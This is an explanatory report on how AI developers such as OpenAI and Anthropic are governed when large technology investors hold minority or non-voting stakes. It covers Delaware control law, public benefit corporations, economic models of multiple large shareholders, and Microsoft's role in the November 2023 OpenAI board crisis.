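# Governance of AI companies with several large minority investors and no controlling shareholder

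## Ownership, votes and control in a company with no dominant investor

The companies that build the most capable AI systems spend far more than their founders could supply, and much of the money comes from a few large technology firms. TIME reported that by May 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Such investors hold minority stakes, meaning less than half of a company's shares. None of them is a controlling shareholder, which is one that can decide shareholder votes or choose most of the directors, whether or not it owns most of the shares.

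OpenAI and Anthropic still each have a controller. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the equity in OpenAI's for-profit company but appoints its board, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Anthropic has been a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules since it listed on the exchange in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a class of non-voting shares belongs primarily to strategic business partners. Anthropic's general counsel told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google owned no voting shares.

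Owning shares, holding votes, and having leverage through contracts are different things, though discussions of these arrangements often confuse them. An ordinary share combines a vote with economic rights, meaning a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale, but lawyers can separate the two. A lender or supplier can also influence a company without owning any shares if the company depends on it heavily enough.

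### Who decides what

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's statute sets the default rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a corporation's business or directs its management, unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) provides otherwise. The officers, including the chief executive, run the company from day to day, and the bylaws or the board determine how they are chosen.

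Shareholders elect the directors. By default, holders of a majority of the votes can also remove a director with or without cause, though they normally need cause if directors serve staggered terms. Shareholders also vote on a few large changes, such as a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets, or dissolution, but the board usually has to propose these first. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, the board also decides when to issue new shares, how many, and at what price.

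Shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model, begin a training run (the long computation that produces a new model), or adopt, loosen or drop a safety policy. A shareholder with 30% of the votes has no more formal say over these decisions than the owner of a single share, and even one with 60% has to work through the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, said in *West Palm Beach Firefighters Pension* that the board remains at the centre of the system even when one stockholder controls the company.

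In practice, management rather than the board may make the decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A Safety and Security Committee inside the non-profit has the authority to halt a release. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

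Shareholders who object to a release can complain, sell, or try to replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive. Replacing directors is slow and imprecise, and it is no faster for a body with a public mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elects a majority of the company's directors. But it cannot make management's everyday decisions, as the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Trustees who disagreed with a decision would have to remove directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

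### Four ways to hold power without most of the shares

The simplest device is a share with extra votes. Delaware law lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, so founders can keep shares that carry many votes each, or a single share whose votes always equal a fixed percentage of the total. The company can also issue non-voting shares, which carry economic rights but no vote on general matters.

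A certificate of incorporation can also give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors. Only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A holder with little or no economic stake can therefore keep its chosen directors on the board. Delaware law also allows some directors more votes than others, so a holder's share of board seats may differ from its directors' share of board votes.

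Protective provisions are contractual vetoes that let a minority investor block listed actions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of a new class of shares. An investor with a veto over a sale cannot force the company to sell, and it cannot delay a model release unless releases are on the list. It may still influence unlisted decisions, because a company that badly wants its consent to one action may make concessions on another.

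Finally, an investor may hold a contract to supply something the company cannot do without, either the next instalment of cash or the computing capacity to train and run its models. Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, has written that anyone in a position to cut off a start-up's funding has control of it, and that venture capital funds pay in stages because they know this. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites a warning by the legal scholar Gad Weiss that venture investors could use staged payments to make an AI company give safety a lower priority, and that technology firms with influence over a start-up could put their own interests first. Weiss (2026) adds that caps on investors' profits often fail when the investors have strategic aims or can benefit through indirect channels. A cloud company whose return on its shares is capped can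 still earn without limit by selling computing to the same developer. It may also have a stake in that developer's competitor, which economists call common ownership.

### A worked example

Suppose investor A owns 30% of a company's shares, investor B owns 25%, the founders own 15% and many small holders own the remaining 30%. With one vote per share, nobody has a majority. A and B together have 55% of the votes, so they can carry any ordinary vote if they agree. A and the founders together have 45%, so they need just over 5% more from the small holders.

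If A's and B's shares become non-voting, A and B keep their economic rights, but only 45 of every 100 shares still vote. The founders hold 15 of those 45, so their share of the vote rises from 15% to 33.3% without their buying any more shares. The small holders have the other 66.7%.

Next, the company issues the founders one special share that has no economic rights but always carries 50.1% of the total votes. The 45 ordinary votes now make up the other 49.9%. The founders hold a third of those, so their total is 50.1 + (49.9 ÷ 3), or about 66.7%.

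| Holder | Economic rights | One vote per share | A and B non-voting | With the special share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Investor B | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Founders | 15% | 15% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Small holders | 30% | 30% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The special share keeps its power because its percentage of the votes is fixed. If A and B sold their shares and those shares regained votes under the new owners, all 100 ordinary shares would vote. Without the special share, the founders would drop from 33.3% of the votes back to 15%, but with it they would have 50.1% plus 15% of the remaining 49.9%, or 57.6%. They could even sell all their ordinary shares and keep a majority of the votes with no claim on the profits, unless the special share's terms caused it to expire.

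### When Delaware law treats a shareholder as a controller

Delaware's legislature rewrote its test of control in 2025, in a law known as Senate Bill 21. Section 144 of the corporation statute now treats a person as a "controlling stockholder" (stockholder is Delaware's word for shareholder) if that person, together with affiliates and associates, meets any one of these conditions:

- owning or controlling a majority of the votes in the general election of directors, or in the election of directors who have most of the votes on the board;
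- having the right, by contract or otherwise, to bring about the election of nominees of its own choosing who form a majority of the board or have most of its votes;
- having power functionally equivalent to that of a majority holder, by virtue of at least one third of the votes together with the power to exercise managerial authority over the business.

Holders who each fall short become a "control group" if an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them takes them over the line.

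In the first version of the example, A has 30% of the votes and is not a controlling shareholder, even if one of its executives runs the company. A and B would become a control group if they agreed to vote together, but not if they only happened to vote the same way. Once A's and B's shares lose their votes, the founders have exactly one third of the votes. They then meet the last condition if they act under an agreement and their managerial authority gives them the equivalent of a majority. The special share removes any doubt about whether they control the company.

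Courts used to apply a looser test for control. In *Guth v. Loft*, a 1939 Delaware case, the court found that Charles Guth controlled a company with about 11% of its stock because he was also its president and chairman. An article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) discusses that ruling alongside two US Supreme Court decisions from the same period, which counted financial dependence and contract rights as possible sources of influence. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025) traces this functional approach into recent case law. Influential commentators attacked the approach as novel, and the legislature then replaced it with the formal definition, at least for purposes of section 144.

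Under section 144 as amended, a cloud company could supply all of an AI developer's computing and hold many non-voting shares without being treated as a controller, unless it could also choose most of the board. The new wording does not cover Laster's argument about cutting off funding, which he made before the amendment. Some professors maintain that the older, judge-made category of controller survives alongside the statutory one. A critic called that thesis "jaw-dropping" in *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The statute's text favours the critic, since it provides that no person counts as a controlling stockholder without meeting the listed criteria. However, the definitions apply only "for purposes of this section".

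A shareholder that counts as a controller owes fiduciary duties to the company and the other shareholders, as the law firm Troutman (2021) explains. The central one is loyalty, which bars a controller from using its position to enrich itself at the others' expense. An ordinary shareholder owes no such duties and may vote in its own interest. Pollman and Will (2025) note that control of this kind can also trigger stringent review by the courts. Judges normally leave business decisions to the directors, but they may examine whether a deal was fair if a controller stands on both sides of it.

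If A were a controller of the company in the example and sold it computing capacity, a shareholder could challenge the contract as self-dealing, and A would want to qualify for one of the statute's safe harbours. One requires approval by a committee of at least two disinterested directors with power to reject the deal. Another requires a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Earlier case law required both, but either is now enough unless the controller is buying out all the other shareholders. A deal that meets neither condition can still stand if it is fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new rules in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. In *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expected the decision to calm several years of upheaval over conflicted deals.

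Since A is not a controller, none of this applies to its supply contract. Directors' conflicts of interest can still matter, for instance if an executive of A sits on the company's board, but a director does not have a conflict merely because A nominated them. This body of law concerns only dealings from which a controller gains something that the other shareholders do not, so it gives nobody a say over whether a model is safe to release.

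### Whom the directors of a public benefit corporation answer to

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Gadinis explained the difference to Ortutay using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Directors of an ordinary company would have had to accept Musk's offer even if they thought him the wrong owner for a public forum, because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

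Delaware law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, but does little to compel them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director satisfies the duty to balance these interests if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that to his knowledge the public has no way to sue.

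Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can bring a claim that directors failed to balance competing interests. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing lowers the minimum from $10 billion of shares to $2 million. An ordinary corporation has no such threshold for a derivative suit (one that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf), according to a text on Open Casebook. The statute bases the threshold on shares, not votes, so A and B in the example would both qualify even after losing their votes.

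Enforcement is therefore lopsided. An investor who loses money because the board held back a model has standing to claim that the board struck the wrong balance, but a member of the public whom a reckless release would harm does not and must rely on other law. Because the test is so deferential, the investor would probably lose, as would a shareholder who sued because the board had been too careless. State attorneys general have their own powers over non-profits, which is how California came to agree terms with OpenAI, but those powers come from the non-profit parent, not the public benefit form.

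Disclosure fills little of the gap. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has done. The board sets the objectives and the standards, and the company need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

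Directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, no matter who put them on the board. Israel stressed this about the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. But directors who want to keep their seats will also consider the wishes of whoever can replace them, and Fried and Reiter define accountability to investors as the investors' power to replace the people in charge.

### No controlling investor, or no controller

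By the end of the worked example, A and B own 55% of the company but cannot decide any vote, while the founders hold 15% of the economic rights and win every general vote. The founders therefore control the company, even though no investor does. OpenAI is in a similar position. The Foundation's 26% would not be enough to win a shareholder vote, but its right to appoint and remove every director meets the second condition in Delaware's definition of a controller.

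Control can also be divided by subject, even where one investor owns everything. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. The next year Unilever used its remaining powers to give the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that people who answer to nobody can harm investors while also defeating their own mission, and they see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive in 2023. Two companies are weak support for a general rule, and the Ben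 & Jerry's arrangement had lasted about two decades. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the Ben & Jerry's episode is good evidence that a right to decide is worth less when someone else runs the operations the decision depends on.

A company with no controller would look like the first version of the example, with one vote per share and no pact between A and B. No single holder could replace the board, so the directors and the chief executive would have considerable freedom until two or three holders combined their votes. Merger authorities can review a stake even without such a pact. In Britain, for example, they can review one that gives its holder only material influence, which is the ability to influence a company's policy without directing it. This is a lower level than de facto control, which is the ability to determine that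 policy in practice without owning a majority of the votes.

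## What economics predicts when several large shareholders share a company

When no shareholder controls a company, the managers' freedom depends on whether the large investors act together and what they want. Economists have modelled this since the 1990s and reached conflicting answers. Large shareholders may monitor the managers and each other. They may also work together to enrich themselves at the small shareholders' expense, block each other's plans, or leave the monitoring to someone else. Nearly all of this theory is about money, and in these models a company is badly governed when its managers or dominant owners take value that belongs to all the shareholders. Better governance therefore means a higher share price, but not necessarily a safer product.

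### Watching the managers and each other

A shareholder who supervises the managers bears the cost, but every shareholder benefits. Suppose an inquiry into the managers' spending would cost $5 million and save the company $20 million. A shareholder with 30% would gain $6 million, so it would pay for the inquiry. If two investors held 15% each, each would gain only $3 million, so neither would pay alone and each would hope the other did. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it is the main reason older theories favoured one large shareholder over several.

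Pagano and Röell (1998), in *The Choice of Stock Ownership Structure*, model a controlling owner who must decide how to sell shares. Selling privately to a few large investors avoids the cost of a stock exchange listing, but investors with that much at stake may monitor the owner more closely than the owner would like. A listing spreads the shares among smaller holders, but the owner cannot choose who they are. The model predicts that large outside shareholders restrain a controlling owner, and that an owner who finds this too restrictive will disperse the shares.

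Economists disagree about how much the additional large shareholders do. *Complex Ownership Structures and Corporate Valuations* (Laeven and Levine, 2007) reads the model as giving conditions under which several large holders check each other and so raise the company's value. *Governance Through Trading and Intervention* (Edmans and Manso, 2011) objects that the extra holders are passive, since one investor of the ideal size does the monitoring and the others only supply the rest of the money the company needs, which lenders could do just as well. If that is right, a company that has several large investors only because it needs so much capital may get no more supervision than it would from one.

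### Coalitions that compete for control

*The balance of power in closely held corporations* (Bennedsen and Wolfenzon, 2000) models a company whose shares have no resale market. The founder cannot afford to keep all the shares and chooses how to divide them. The large holders then compete to form a group with more than half the votes, because whoever controls the company can take private benefits, which are gains that the other shareholders do not receive. The winning group is the one with the smallest combined economic rights among those that hold a majority of votes, because its members bear the least of the cost of what they take.

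Suppose a deal would cost the company $100 million but bring $40 million to whoever controls the company. A controller with 27% of the economic rights would bear $27 million of the loss and gain $13 million overall. A coalition with 51% would bear $51 million and lose $11 million overall, so it would reject the deal. If the founder spreads the votes so that nobody has a majority, shareholders have to form coalitions to gain control, and those coalitions bear more of the losses they cause. In the model, this works best when the large stakes are similar in size, because uneven stakes make it easier to form a voting majority with a small share of the economic rights.

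### How much power a stake carries

A holder's bargaining power in such a contest can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The Shapley-Shubik index measures this power using every possible order in which holders could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, one holder's votes turn the coalition from losing to winning. A holder's index is the share of orders in which its votes do this.

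In an example with four holders, W, X, Y and Z have 27%, 26%, 24% and 23% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. Only two pairs can pass it alone, W and X with 53% and W and Y with 51%. W and Z fall short with exactly 50%, as do X and Y. Any three holders can pass it. The four holders can add their votes in 24 different orders, and the table groups these orders by which holder's votes bring the total above half.

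| Holder | Votes | Orderings in which this holder is decisive | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | XWYZ, XWZY, YWXZ, YWZX, XYWZ, YXWZ, XZWY, ZXWY, YZWX, ZYWX | 10/24 |
| X | 26% | WXYZ, WXZY, WZXY, ZWXY, YZXW, ZYXW | 6/24 |
| Y | 24% | WYXZ, WYZX, WZYX, ZWYX, XZYW, ZXYW | 6/24 |
| Z | 23% | XYZW, YXZW | 2/24 |

Z has one percentage point less than Y but only a third of Y's power, because Z cannot form a majority with any single partner. Small trades can change this abruptly. If Z bought half a percentage point from X, its stake and W's would total 50.5%. Z's index would double to 4/24, X's would fall to 4/24, and W's would rise to 12/24 even though W bought nothing.

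The index treats every order as equally likely, but some alliances between real investors are more likely than others. If economic rights match votes, Bennedsen and Wolfenzon's model predicts a single coalition, W and Y, because their combined 51% is the smallest majority available. The index is also uninformative once somebody has a majority. Anthropic's founders, voting together, have an index of 1 on general matters, and everyone else has 0. A holder of non-voting shares has an index of 0 in any company, however large the holding.

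### Disagreement and deadlock

*Sharing of Control as a Corporate Governance Mechanism* (Gomes and Novaes, 2001) models a company in which each of several large shareholders can veto business decisions. Disagreement among them can block projects that would benefit them as a group at small shareholders' expense, but it can also block good projects. An earlier version of the theory, *Multiple large shareholders in corporate governance* (Novaes, 1999), attributes both effects to bargaining problems and concludes that the best ownership structure also includes some shareholders with no control.

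On this theory, shared control is more likely to be worthwhile in companies that tend to invest too much, whose cash flows are expensive to verify, or that need a great deal of outside finance. AI developers need extreme amounts of finance, so they look like natural candidates. But the theory assumes that shareholders can veto business decisions in general, while protective provisions cover only listed actions. *When Should Control Be Shared?* observes that companies share control mostly through contractual vetoes of this kind rather than board votes. Deadlock therefore seems much more likely over a new class of shares than over the release of an AI model.

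### The threat of selling

Edmans and Manso's own model needs neither votes nor vetoes. A manager who owns some of the shares chooses how hard to work, and *n* large holders, who divide a fixed total stake equally, choose how much effort to put into intervening. The company's value is

value = M × log(1 + manager's effort) + H × log(1 + holders' combined effort) + chance,

where M and H measure how productive each kind of effort is. The large holders then learn the true value, which the market does not know, and buy or sell shares alongside uninformed traders. If the manager has done badly they sell, the price falls, and the manager's own shares lose value.

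In this setting, a single large shareholder disciplines the manager poorly. Heavy selling would reveal what the shareholder knows and lower the price it gets, so it sells sparingly, and the price reflects only half of its private information. Several shareholders cannot coordinate to hold back, so each trades more heavily for fear that the others will take the profit. With *n* shareholders, the price reflects n/(n + 1) of their private information, which is two thirds with two shareholders and four fifths with four. The manager's reward for effort rises in the same proportion.

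Intervention, by contrast, weakens as the number of holders *n* grows. This is a free-rider problem, since each holder counts only the gain on its own, smaller fraction of the total stake. The number of holders that maximises the company's value is M/H − 1, where M is the productivity of the manager's effort and H is that of the holders'. If the manager's effort is five times as productive, the best number is four. Concentrated ownership is better where investors have more to contribute than the manager, as Edmans and Manso suggest of activists and venture capitalists.

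Their evidence that investors behave like this comes partly from a survey in which 80% of institutions had used selling to govern companies and 66% had voted against management. For selling to work this way, however, the shareholders must have better information than the market and be free to trade on it. In an extension of the model where information is costly, some shareholders do not acquire it if there are too many of them.

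### What studies of real companies found

Companies with several large shareholders are common. In the 2006 version of their paper, Laeven and Levine report that 34% of 1,657 listed companies in Western Europe had at least two shareholders with 10% or more of the votes each, though these companies made up only 18% of total market value. The studies mostly compare companies by Tobin's Q, roughly the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. A low Q may mean that investors expect insiders to take some of the profits.

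Benjamin Maury and Anete Pajuste studied 136 non-financial Finnish companies from 1993 to 2000, in a chapter of Pajuste's *Corporate Governance and Controlling Shareholders* (2004) that became a journal article in 2005. Every company had at least one shareholder with 10% or more of the votes. In regressions on 612 yearly observations that controlled for size, debt, growth, industry and year, having more than one such shareholder made no significant difference to Tobin's Q. But Q was 0.32 higher, against an average of 1.39, when there were at least three such shareholders and the top two did not hold a majority between them, which left them open to challenge. Only about 9% of the observations met those conditions.

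Who the holders were also mattered. In companies where a family was the largest holder, ten extra percentage points of votes held by a second family were associated with a Q about 0.2 lower, while ten extra points held by a non-family investor, typically a financial institution, were associated with a Q about 0.4 higher. Maury and Pajuste infer that families find it easier to collude with each other than with a regulated institution. This is plausible, but each result is based on fewer than 40 companies.

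They also found that Q was 0.27 lower when the largest holder's share of the votes was twice its share of the economic rights than when the two were equal. This finding is the closest to the founders' special share in the earlier worked example, but it cannot be extended to that case. The founders had 66.7% of the votes and 15% of the economic rights, a ratio above 4, while the highest ratio in the Finnish data was 2.76.

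Laeven and Levine compared company valuations at the end of 2000 with the gap between the economic rights of the two largest holders, using ownership data from 1996 to 1999 in 13 countries. A gap 24 percentage points wider was associated with a Tobin's Q that was 0.22 lower, or about 18% of the median. Among companies with several large holders and no majority owner, the same difference was associated with a Q that was 0.96 lower, about 72% of the median. Because no holder in this group has more than half the votes, a 24-point difference is very large, and the 0.22 estimate is the better guide to ordinary differences. The association was weaker in countries with strong legal protection for shareholders, which is consistent with private benefits driving it.

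Neither result shows that dividing the stakes more evenly would make a given company more valuable. Laeven and Levine acknowledge that they had no data over time for each company and no way to isolate the effect of ownership. When Maury and Pajuste used the previous year's ownership instead, their measure based on the gaps between stakes remained statistically significant, but the one based on the Shapley index did not.

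*The Cost of Multiple Large Shareholders* (Cai and colleagues, 2016) reports that among Chinese companies from 2003 to 2011, value peaked when the second-largest shareholder's stake was about 40% of the largest shareholder's. Value fell as the two stakes approached equality, which the paper attributes to collusion. A company with the stakes of W and X, at 27% and 26%, would therefore look well governed on the European estimates but badly governed on the Chinese ones.

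Other studies tend to favour shared control. *Private benefits extraction in closely-held corporations* found that companies performed better when the controlling group held a larger stake and, for a given stake, when the group had more members. Barroso Casado, Burkert and colleagues (2016) found in *Shareholder Protection* that companies listed in Switzerland adopted more formal governance mechanisms when they had several large shareholders. *Shareholding control configuration, corporate governance and firm value* found that majority control lowered the value of Brazilian companies, while shared and dispersed control raised it.

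All this evidence comes from companies very unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. Among the companies in Laeven and Levine's sample with several large holders and no majority owner, 86% had a family as the largest or second-largest holder. Only a small fraction of the large owners were widely held industrial companies, the category closest to a cloud provider.

### Holders without votes, who are also suppliers and cannot easily sell

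The coalition model doesn't apply if the large investors have no votes, because they can't help form a majority. Losing votes also weakens monitoring. Maury and Pajuste assume that anyone with more than 10% can order an audit, and Finnish law gives such holders the right to request an extraordinary meeting or appoint an additional auditor. An investor with no votes and no comparable right can watch the managers but needs some other way to influence them, such as a contract. Deadlock is still possible, because a contract can give an investor a veto. Investors can also still threaten to sell, at least in principle.

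An investor's incentives change when it also supplies the company. The $100 million deal in the coalition example could be an order for computing capacity that the developer does not need and that costs the supplier $60 million to provide. A supplier with 27% of the economic rights would make $40 million on the order and lose $27 million through its shares, leaving it $13 million better off. In the models, large holders gain by stopping managers from overspending, but a cloud company may gain if managers overspend on its services. Two cloud companies may disagree only about which of them gets the order. Outside interests can also affect bargaining power. Vravosinos (2025), in *Corporate control under common ownership*, criticises the standard model for ruling out any influence from shareholders' stakes in competing firms.

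The models differ on whether it matters that a holder cannot sell. Bennedsen and Wolfenzon assume that holders cannot, but Edmans and Manso's model barely works under that condition because it relies on holders punishing bad management by selling and lowering the share price. Bainbridge, in *Close Corporations*, identifies the lack of a secondary market as a hallmark of the closely held company, and without that market there is no share price to lower. A privately negotiated sale is a poor substitute, since a buyer of a large stake investigates before paying and the seller cannot profit from hidden bad news.

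Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its shares a market price, so this form of discipline is now possible there. But insider-trading law restricts trading by anyone who holds important confidential information, and a major supplier may well hold some. A lower share price also hurts only people with a financial interest in it, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have none.

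### What the AI cases can test

If large investors restrain managers, there should be cases where an investor objected and the managers gave up a plan they preferred. Agreement alone is weak evidence of restraint, since both sides may have wanted the same thing. Restraint in the economists' sense could also make a company less cautious. An investor whose returns depend on sales has a reason to oppose a costly delay to a release, and that opposition would count as good monitoring in these models.

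Evidence of deadlock should appear in restructurings, sales and the terms of new shares, where investors have vetoes. A dispute over one of these that delayed financing for months would support Gomes and Novaes's account of deadlock, even if the company kept releasing models. If such decisions went through quickly despite several vetoes, either the investors' interests were aligned or they received something in return for their consent. The terms of the settlement should help show which explanation is right.

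Managers are most likely to go unchecked when investors have no votes, cannot sell their shares, and earn enough as suppliers to tolerate poor decisions. Even then, if Microsoft, Amazon or Google failed to stop a decision, the managers were unchecked only if the OpenAI Foundation, or Anthropic's founders and trustees, also did not act.

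## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2023: the largest investor without a vote

From 2019 to 2023 Microsoft was by far the largest investor in OpenAI but had no vote on who ran the company. That power belonged to the board of a non-profit, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. Microsoft helped reverse the dismissal, mainly by offering jobs to Altman and the staff.

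### A capped-profit company under a non-profit board

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit. Its stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power, and they began to discuss for-profit structures. In March 2019 the non-profit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Under the terms that OpenAI announced, the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get everything above that. Later investors negotiated their own caps, which Altman said in 2021 were down to single-digit multiples, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

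Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the profit cap would restrain anyone much. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in court filings, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GeekWire reported from later testimony that by January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the amount invested. Hood's email supports Weiss's argument that a profit cap does little to restrain an investor who can also earn money as a supplier.

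The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary through a management company that the non-profit owned outright. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Its 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator. Microsoft never appointed one, and the 2023 agreements did not include this right.

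Under the protective provisions of the 2019 agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the outside money. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of that money, so it could block any of them alone. It had no such power over the choice of chief executive, whom the board could dismiss without anyone's permission (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

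Microsoft's commercial contracts gave it further rights. It was OpenAI's only supplier of computing and had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, except AGI, though OpenAI could also sell products based on that technology. Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

Microsoft's money arrived in stages, and the prospect of the next stage affected how OpenAI behaved. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response. Her testimony is second-hand evidence that Microsoft made this demand, but direct evidence that OpenAI's managers acted as if it had. The episode fits Laster's argument that whoever can cut off a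 start-up's funding controls the start-up.

OpenAI's managers sometimes told Microsoft more than they told the board. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two of the non-profit's directors learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. In January 2023 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether he had a preference about when to start charging for it, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Altman has said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology. But he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

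### Friday 17 November: the vote

Much of the evidence about the crisis comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has a competing AI business. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and that Microsoft had helped them. Witnesses testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, but several had large financial interests in the outcome, and Musk's lawyers had selected many of the documents. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the judge dismissed that claim along with the others.

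At the start of November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. These outsiders held no equity in OpenAI. They had half the votes, so they needed one more for a majority.

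In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

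The four voted unanimously to dismiss Altman and removed Brockman from the board. On Thursday evening they told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon Pacific time that he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) immediately announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

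Microsoft had no vote in the board's decision on Friday, but a Microsoft director would probably not have changed the result. If Microsoft had still had its right to a seat and its director had sided with Altman and Brockman, the four directors who voted to remove Altman would still have won by four votes to three. The seat might not have given Microsoft earlier warning either, since the four had kept their plan from the other two directors.

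### Saturday and Sunday: the job offer

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to say he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to create a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. This was enough to match employees' pay and their unvested equity, which is equity promised to staff who stay long enough. It comes to about $31 million for each of roughly 800 employees.

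Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and recalled the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks were very brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

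Late on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft. He said in his deposition that this was not his preference, but that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for Microsoft's competitors. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

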